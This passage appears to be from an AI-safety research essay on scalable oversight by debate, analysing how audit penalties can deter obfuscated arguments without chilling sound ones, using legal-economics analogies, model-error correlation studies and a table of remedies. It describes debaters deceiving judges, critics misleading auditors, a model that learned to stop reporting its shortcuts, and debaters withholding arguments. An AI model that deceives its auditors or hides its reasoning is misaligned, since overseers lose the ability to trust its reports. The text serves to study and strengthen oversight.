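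Whether declining these validation tasks was too cautious depends on how bad a failure is. Under the values Agarwal and colleagues assign to outcomes, declining was better for the overseer than attempting the tasks unless the auditor would have caught at least about 64% of the failures (ignoring false alarms). This looks like useful caution, which is what one would expect given that the solver's reward for a working program depended on test results, whatever the auditor thought.

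A chilled debater might produce a similar gap, because it would give up long arguments on hard questions, where it fails more often. Suppose its forced arguments fail on 40% of the questions it avoided and 20% of all questions. Then 60% of the arguments it withheld were still sound. The overseer should therefore check how many forced arguments succeed on the avoided questions, as well as whether they fail more often than average.

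The test is also harder to run in debate, because a short, evasive claim can take any form, whereas a programming model declines with a fixed marker that software can block. To prevent such claims, the overseer would have to demand something like a numbered argument with every step stated, and the debater might just pad it.

The test fails altogether if training has removed the debater's ability to argue at length. A debater that has made only short claims for thousands of training steps may have become bad at long proofs. Its forced arguments would then fail, and the overseer would conclude that it had been right to avoid them, even if it could have argued them soundly before the penalty. Saving a copy of the debater from before the penalty and giving it the same questions would expose this mistake:

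| Copy from before the penalty | Penalised debater when forced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound | Mostly sound | Chilling, with the ability intact |
| Mostly sound | Mostly flawed | Lost ability, possibly because of chilling |
| Mostly flawed | Mostly flawed | Useful caution |
| Mostly flawed | Mostly sound | New ability that the debater isn't using |

In the second case, briefly training the debater on long arguments without the penalty could help show how much ability it has lost. If it soon argues as well as the old copy, it probably still had the ability and the forced test failed to reveal it.

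## Ways to protect sound complex arguments while keeping deterrence

Suppose an overseer finds that audits flag 20% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones. In the running example (p at 1%, b at 0.1 and g at 0.3), no penalty can both deter obfuscated arguments and keep sound complex ones worth making. The expected penalty for a sound argument is a third of that for a flawed one, but it must be a quarter or less for a penalty to do both. The overseer can either reduce that fraction or change the rewards so that a third is low enough.

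The error rates below are invented unless they come from a named study.

### A second audit

Much as courts let convicted people appeal, an overseer can send every flagged argument to a second auditor and deduct reward only if both auditors flag it. If their mistakes are independent, both flag a sound argument 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and a flawed one 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Penalties from about 94 to 250 then deter flawed arguments without discouraging sound complex ones. The minimum rises from 75 to 94 because more flawed arguments escape the penalty when both auditors must flag them.

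If 95% of audited arguments are sound, the first auditor flags 22% of all audited arguments, so checking those again adds only about a fifth to the work. Kaplow (2013) observes that economists have mostly studied the final decision in a trial, although many cases end earlier. A quick first audit that clears most arguments would leave more time for a careful check of the rest.

But a second auditor who usually agrees with the first helps little. Suppose the second auditor confirms 70% of wrongful flags and 80% of correct ones. The rates become 14% for sound arguments and 48% for flawed ones, so the rate for sound arguments is still more than a quarter of the rate for flawed ones. For any penalty to work, an auditor who confirms 80% of correct flags can confirm at most 60% of wrongful ones.

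Language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation r carries about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges, or about 2.2 for these nine. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%.

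Some of the items were ambiguous, so a shared "error" may sometimes have been a reasonable minority reading. But when Kohli looked only at items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Newer models may be more likely to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to 400 questions. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though three different companies built them. Leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models.

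If two auditors' mistakes have correlation r, both flag a sound argument with probability w² + r × w(1 − w), and the same formula with d in place of w applies to flawed arguments. Assuming that r is the same for both kinds of argument, the results are:

| Correlation between auditors | Sound arguments flagged by both | Flawed arguments flagged by both | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 36.0% | 94 to 250 |
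| 0.07 | 5.1% | 37.7% | 92 to 195 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 45.4% | 85 to 98 |
| 0.50 | 12.0% | 48.0% | 83 only |
| 0.56 | 13.0% | 49.4% | None |

Two leading models from different companies might therefore fail where a leading model and a much weaker one succeed. The small models that Hossain and colleagues tested with the same kind of prompt were right about 66% of the time. If a second auditor had that accuracy on both sound and flawed arguments, and its mistakes were independent of the first auditor's, penalties from 91 to 147 would work. On a 400-step proof, though, a small model might do no better than chance. It would confirm half of all flags, correct or not, and no penalty would work.

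Neither study tested audits of long arguments, so an overseer would have to measure the correlation on planted long arguments. The second auditor also shouldn't know that another auditor has flagged the argument, because knowing this could make them agree with the flag.

### A higher standard of proof

Instead of adding an auditor, the overseer can require stronger evidence before a flag counts. Suppose auditors mark each flag as strong or weak:

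| Result of the audit | Sound arguments | Flawed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 5% | 35% |
| Weak flag | 15% | 25% |
| Pass | 80% | 40% |

If only strong flags carry a penalty, the wrongful flag rate w falls to 5% and the correct flag rate d falls to 35%. Penalties from 100 to 200 then deter dishonest arguments without discouraging honest complex ones. The stricter standard removes three quarters of the wrongful flags but only about two fifths of the correct ones. If it had cut w only to 12%, it would have failed, because 12 is more than a quarter of 35.

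This standard looks worse by Png's measure because it narrows the gap between d and w from 40 points to 30. The overseer can compensate for a smaller gap with a larger penalty, but not for a w that is too large a fraction of d.

Courts can't always make up for a smaller gap by awarding more. In *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* (Demougin and Fluet, 2004), people who cause accidents can't pay more than they own. Demougin and Fluet find that deterrence is then greatest if the court rules against the defendant whenever the accident and the other evidence are more likely to have resulted from carelessness than from care. They regard this rule as close to the more-likely-than-not standard in English and American civil cases. Civil courts in continental Europe demand more certainty, which Demougin and Fluet explain as a compromise between deterring carelessness and avoiding mistaken verdicts for its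 own sake.

Their analysis also suggests that an auditor should ignore evidence that a debater's own conduct can't change. Suppose research showed that female doctors were generally more careful than male ones. A court that used this fact might guess correctly more often whether a doctor had been careless, but it would give each doctor less reason to be careful, since no doctor could change the statistic by taking more care. Similarly, an auditor who grows suspicious of an argument because other debaters have recently been dishonest gives the debater making it less reason to be honest.

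Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, lists the main conditions under which the lower civil standard is best: only efficiency matters, people are risk-neutral, sanctions impose no loss on society, and people can be sued without having broken the law. Random audits of a model in training come close to meeting all four. But Mungan (2011), in *A Utilitarian Justification for Heightened Standards of Proof in Criminal Trials*, notes that innocent people also take precautions against being convicted by mistake, which makes wrongful convictions more harmful than wrongful acquittals and can justify a higher standard. A debater that replaces a sound proof with a vague claim is taking this kind of precaution, and it deprives the judge of the proof.

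A higher standard of proof helps only if auditors are less confident when they are wrong, but an auditor who has misunderstood a definition may be certain that a sound step fails. A very strict standard could also be useless against obfuscated arguments, which are designed to make flaws hard to locate. If auditors had to name the exact faulty step and prove that it was false, they might flag only 10% of flawed arguments and 3% of sound ones, and at those rates no penalty would deter flawed arguments without also discouraging sound ones.

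### Penalties that depend on the strength of the evidence

The overseer could keep penalising weak flags, but less heavily than strong ones. Lando (2004), in *The Size of the Sanction Should Depend on the Weight of the Evidence*, recommends this for criminal courts. Suppose a crime has a 20% chance of leading to a trial with DNA evidence, after which the court is 99% sure of guilt, and a 20% chance of leading to one with only witness testimony, after which it is 90% sure. If both trials lead to three years in prison, an offender can expect 1.13 years. If the sentence is instead five years with DNA evidence and one year with only testimony, the offender can expect 1.17 years, although the total prison time across everyone convicted stays the same. Deterrence increases because the longer sentence falls on guilty people more often.

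Lando assumed that convicting innocent people doesn't itself weaken deterrence. *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2019) uses a more general model to show that adding an intermediate verdict can always improve on the best two-verdict system. The change only shortens sentences for some people convicted on weaker evidence, so nobody's sentence or chance of conviction has to rise.

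In the debate example, a weak flag might carry a fifth of the penalty for a strong one. An audited sound argument then loses on average 5% + 15%/5 = 8% of the full penalty, and a flawed one loses 35% + 25%/5 = 40%. Full penalties from 94 to 125 work. No flat penalty for every flag works, but penalising only strong flags allows a wider range, from 100 to 200.

Weak flags are poor evidence of a flaw because auditors give them to sound arguments 60% as often as to flawed ones. Even a small penalty for them therefore raises the fraction that the overseer is trying to reduce. A later model, in *Judicial Mechanism Design* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2021), supports the all-or-nothing approach. The best sentence for a defendant who claims to be innocent is either nothing or the maximum, depending on whether the evidence passes a threshold. This makes a false claim of innocence as unattractive as possible,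 and guilty defendants accept a plea bargain instead. In debate, a short claim can play a similar role to the plea bargain, as a safe choice for a debater that has no sound argument.

The two papers by Siegel and Strulovici reach different conclusions partly because only the later one lets guilty defendants separate themselves from innocent ones by accepting a plea. The earlier one also counts the direct harm of imprisoning innocent people. The nearest equivalent in debate is the loss of honest debaters' arguments.

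Graded penalties can still help if the training software limits how much reward it deducts. With a limit of 90, penalising only strong flags no longer deters obfuscation. Adding a penalty of 30 for weak flags restores deterrence and leaves the sound argument worth 0.01 more than a short claim. Counting the strongest of the weak flags as strong would have a similar effect.

Grading also assumes that the evidence against sound arguments is usually weaker. Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, finds some support for this in American courts, where people later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicts. But among the exonerated, sentences were longer when the evidence had looked stronger, for example because of a false confession. An innocent person who looks very guilty is therefore both more likely to be convicted and likely to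 receive a longer sentence. If half of the wrongful flags in the debate example were strong, so that 10% of sound arguments received a strong flag, neither the graded penalty nor the stricter standard would work.

The auditor should not also set the penalty. *Sentencing discretion and burdens of proof* shows that anyone who decides both guilt and punishment has a reason, when unsure, to convict but choose a light sentence. An auditor with the same freedom might flag doubtful arguments that it would otherwise pass. Having auditors report only the strength of the evidence, and applying a fixed schedule of penalties, would reduce this temptation.

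### Compensation after a successful appeal

Many legal systems pay people they have wrongly punished. Yahagi (2022) reports in *Law Enforcement with Compensation Statutes for Legal Error* that the US federal government, the District of Columbia and 37 states have such rules. In Yahagi's model, an innocent person who faces charges is either convicted and fined or cleared and compensated. Compensation raises the average payoff from staying innocent, so it can strengthen deterrence without a larger fine.

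An appeal in debate could return the lost reward and add a further payment. Take the second auditor who confirms 70% of wrongful flags and 80% of correct ones, which was not enough to make any penalty work. If a successful appeal also pays a sum equal to the penalty F, then:

- After a wrongful flag, the debater loses 0.7F − 0.3F = 0.4F on average.
- After a correct flag, it loses 0.8F − 0.2F = 0.6F on average.

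Since audits wrongly flag 20% of sound arguments and correctly flag 60% of flawed ones, the average loss per audit is 0.08F for a sound argument and 0.36F for a flawed one, where F is the penalty. With this compensation, penalties from 107 to 125 deter flawed arguments without discouraging sound ones. Half as much compensation would not have been enough.

If compensation exceeds about 2.3 times the penalty, a debater gains on average from a wrongful flag and can profit by making sound arguments look suspicious. Compensation also rewards dishonest debaters who win appeals, so it works only if appeals overturn wrongful flags more often than correct ones.

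Yahagi also objects that compensation can discourage officials from looking for their own mistakes. In the model, a police force that uncovers a wrongful charge has to compensate the victim. Finding errors also reduces crime by making honesty more attractive. When compensation rises, a force that cares a lot about reducing crime will look harder for errors, but one that cares less will search less, and the extra wrongful convictions can weaken deterrence.

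An overseer can avoid part of this problem because extra reward for a model doesn't have to come out of anyone's budget. If the auditor is also a model in training, the compensation should not reduce the auditor's reward, and someone else should hear the appeals. The people who run the audits may still prefer not to find that their audits flag a fifth of sound arguments, so they shouldn't decide which cases to reopen.

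### Punishing only known flaws

Penalties for honest mistakes can also discourage debaters from making long arguments, even if audits never flag a sound one. The *New York Times v. Sullivan* rule protects critics from liability for false statements unless they knew the statements were false or were reckless about the truth. An overseer could likewise limit penalties to flaws the debater knew about.

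The requirement could also protect sound arguments, because an auditor who wrongly rejects a step would still have to find evidence that the debater knew the step was wrong. Suppose auditors believe they have found such evidence after 30% of wrongful flags and 60% of correct flags on obfuscated arguments. Then w falls to 6% and d to 36%, and penalties from 100 to 167 work.

But a debater who makes an obfuscated argument may not know which step is flawed, as in the RSA-2048 example. If the rule required knowledge of the particular flaw, anyone who built an argument this way would escape punishment, and the detection rate d would fall to zero for the arguments the audits are meant to deter.

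The rule would have to cover the conclusion as well as the steps. A debater that defends an answer it believes is false deserves the penalty even if it can't find its own error. The "reckless" part of the *Sullivan* rule is also useful when a debater builds on ten claims, each with an even chance of being true. The debater may not know that any particular claim is false, but it has good reason to think that at least one is.

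The overseer could find out what a debater believes by asking it the same question when it has no answer to defend. If the debater gives an answer a 5% chance of being right and then argues for it at length, that is some evidence of dishonesty. When the evidence is uncertain, the overseer could scale the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Teichman (2017) considers such graded punishments when there is doubt about a defendant's state of mind as well as about what the defendant did.

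The main difficulty is that training could change the debater's answers about its beliefs, which serve as the evidence. Google's accidental penalty partly taught a model to stop writing about its shortcuts. If admitting doubt leads to a penalty, a debater may similarly learn to report confidence in whatever it expects to argue. The overseer could keep these answers out of training and use them only to measure dishonesty, but then the answers couldn't deter dishonesty.

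The requirement also doesn't fit debates that assign one side the wrong answer. That debater has to argue for something it believes is false, so the requirement would penalise it for arguing its assigned side.

### Paying more for complex arguments

The remedies so far try to make punishment more accurate. An overseer can instead reward complex arguments more, much as a government subsidises useful activities that people would otherwise do too little of. With w at 20% and d at 60%, some penalty can deter dishonest arguments without discouraging honest complex ones if b is at least half of g. Since g is 0.3, b has to rise from 0.1 to at least 0.15.

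A bonus of 0.05 for every long argument would achieve this only if the penalty were 75. A bonus of 0.1 would allow penalties from 75 to 100. The same bonus can go to sound and obfuscated arguments, because it leaves the difference between them unchanged and makes both more attractive than a short claim.

That is also the danger. Suppose the penalty is 70, and the overseer adds a bonus of 0.05 without changing it:

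| | Short claim | Sound complex argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Bonus of 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The bonus makes the sound argument worth making, but it raises the payoff of the obfuscated argument by the same amount. As a result, the debater switches from short claims to obfuscated arguments, which is probably worse. The bonus helps only if the overseer also raises the penalty.

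Rewarding arguments that pass an audit can protect sound complex arguments while still deterring obfuscated ones. Suppose 1% of long arguments are audited, and each audited argument gains 10 if it passes and loses 75 if it is flagged, a difference of 85. If audits flag 20% of sound arguments and 60% of obfuscated ones, the sound argument is worth 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 75) = 0.03 on average, and the obfuscated one is worth 0.4 + 0.01 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 75) = −0.01. Short claims must not earn the same reward, or they would become the best choice again.

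The overseer therefore has to decide which arguments count as complex. If length is the test, debaters will pad their arguments and write long ones for questions that have good short answers, which wastes the judge's time and gives auditors more to misread. It would be safer to reward complexity only on questions where the overseer already has reason to think a short argument won't be enough. Identifying those questions takes work, and misjudging one could discourage debaters from finding a simpler proof.

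### Penalties for false accusations

Opponents may cause some wrongful flags, since in a strictly zero-sum debate they would gain the penalty that the flagged debater loses. With a penalty of 85, a critic that misleads auditors into flagging 40% of sound arguments instead of 20% gains an average of 0.01 × 0.2 × 85 = 0.17, more than the 0.1 advantage of a sound complex argument over a short claim. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics invented quotations and quibbled over wording just to win ordinary verdicts.

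The simplest remedy is to deduct the penalty from the flagged debater without giving it to the critic. The critic still benefits from persuading the judge, but it gains nothing extra from fooling an auditor. A stronger remedy is to penalise the critic whenever an audit finds its objection false. If the critic gains G for a correct objection and loses L for a false one, it should object only if its chance of being right exceeds L / (G + L). This threshold is 50% when G and L are equal, and 90% when L is nine times G.

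Such a penalty could work if it discourages false objections more than correct ones. Suppose it reduces wrongful flags from 20% to 10% but also reduces correct flags from 60% to 50%, because critics keep some valid doubts to themselves. Penalties on debaters from 75 to 100 would then work. If correct flags fell to 35% instead, no penalty on debaters would work.

In an obfuscated argument, a critic may be sure that one of 100 steps is wrong but have only a 1% chance of picking the right one, so any serious penalty for a false accusation will stop it from objecting. To avoid this, the rules should let a critic claim that an argument contains an error somewhere, and that claim should be judged separately from a claim about a particular step. Prover-estimator debate goes further by having the critic give probabilities.

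In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, a related problem arises when the auditor is also learning. With the auditor's rewards from the earlier example, 45% of answers are aligned in equilibrium, and doubling the penalty for a false accusation reduces this to 30%. The larger penalty makes auditing riskier, so the auditor benefits from it only when more answers are bad. If the overseer orders audits at random, how often they happen doesn't depend on this incentive, but an auditor that is free to decide how closely to look would still respond to it.

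### Payoffs that are not zero-sum

Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a different way to score the debaters. One side makes a proposal, and the two sides then take turns replying. After each reply, a human decides whether it seems to defeat the previous statement. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gains no points. Points add up over the debate, which may end at random after any turn.

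The loss for a exposed false reply has to be larger than the gain from making it because the debate may end before the opponent can respond. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and a debater makes a false reply that fools the judge until the opponent exposes it. The debater gains 1 point immediately and has a 90% chance of losing points on the next turn. If the loss were 1 point, the debater would gain 0.1 points on average by lying. With a loss of 2 points, the debater would lose 0.8 points on average, so conceding is better. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, a debater that has already made a false claim would keep defending it for even a slim chance of winning.

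This scoring would also remove one obstacle to punishing known lies. Demski notes that in ordinary debate one side is expected to argue for a wrong answer, so a penalty for lying could stall training. If the second debater can concede when the first gives a good answer, neither has to lie, and the overseer can penalise either one for lying.

Vojtěch Kovařík argued that debate should stay zero-sum. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise its chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keep quiet if it means both sides lose. More broadly, Kovařík worried that any shared interest between the debaters could lead them to overlook each other's mistakes.

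Demski replied that the example is mainly an argument against penalizing unclear debates, which this scoring doesn't do, but agreed that the broader worry applies if the debaters aren't already honest. By Demski's rough estimate, a correct objection is worth making only if it is at least twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. Suppose the objection persuades the judge 60% of the time. If the opponent has a 20% chance of defeating it with a false reply, objecting scores 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average. If that chance is 35%, objecting loses 0.1 on average, and an honest debater should concede.

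When judges are easily fooled, the scoring has the same fault as a severe audit penalty, because saying nothing is safe and making a sound argument risks a mistaken loss. Demski also argued that honest debates would be very short, so the models would get little practice at exposing dishonest arguments.

After a discussion in the comments, Demski conceded that the essay gave little reason to prefer this scoring to zero-sum scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest from dishonest play under either system. The proposal is most useful for showing that debaters need a way to concede without being rewarded for giving up too soon.

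### Comparing the remedies

The ranges below all assume a baseline in which audits flag 20% of sound arguments and 60% of flawed ones. They also depend on the assumed effect of each remedy, so a wider range doesn't mean a remedy is better. A second audit and a higher standard of proof are the easiest remedies to test in advance, because an overseer can try them on planted arguments without changing how debaters are rewarded.

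| Remedy | Assumed effect | Penalties that work | Main cost | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second audit | Independent auditors: w = 4%, d = 36% | 94 to 250 | Checking flagged arguments again | Auditors often share mistakes |
| Higher standard of proof | Only strong flags count: w = 5%, d = 35% | 100 to 200 | More missed flaws | Auditors can be confident and wrong |
| Graded penalties | A weak flag carries a fifth of the full penalty | 94 to 125 | Auditors must rate their evidence | Ignoring weak flags may work better |
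| Compensation | Successful appeals return the penalty and pay the same again | 107 to 125 | Hearing appeals | Auditors may avoid finding their own errors |
| Punishing only known flaws | Auditors must find evidence of knowledge: w = 6%, d = 36% | 100 to 167 | Finding out what a debater believes | A debater may not know where its flaw is |
| Bonus for complexity | b rises to 0.2 | 75 to 100 | Deciding which arguments qualify | Obfuscated arguments earn the bonus too |
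| Penalties for false accusations | Critics mislead auditors less: w = 10%, d = 50% | 75 to 100 | Auditing objections as well as arguments | Critics may withhold correct objections |
| Demski's payoffs | Debaters can concede without losing points | Not comparable | Judging every turn | Honest debaters may concede too early |
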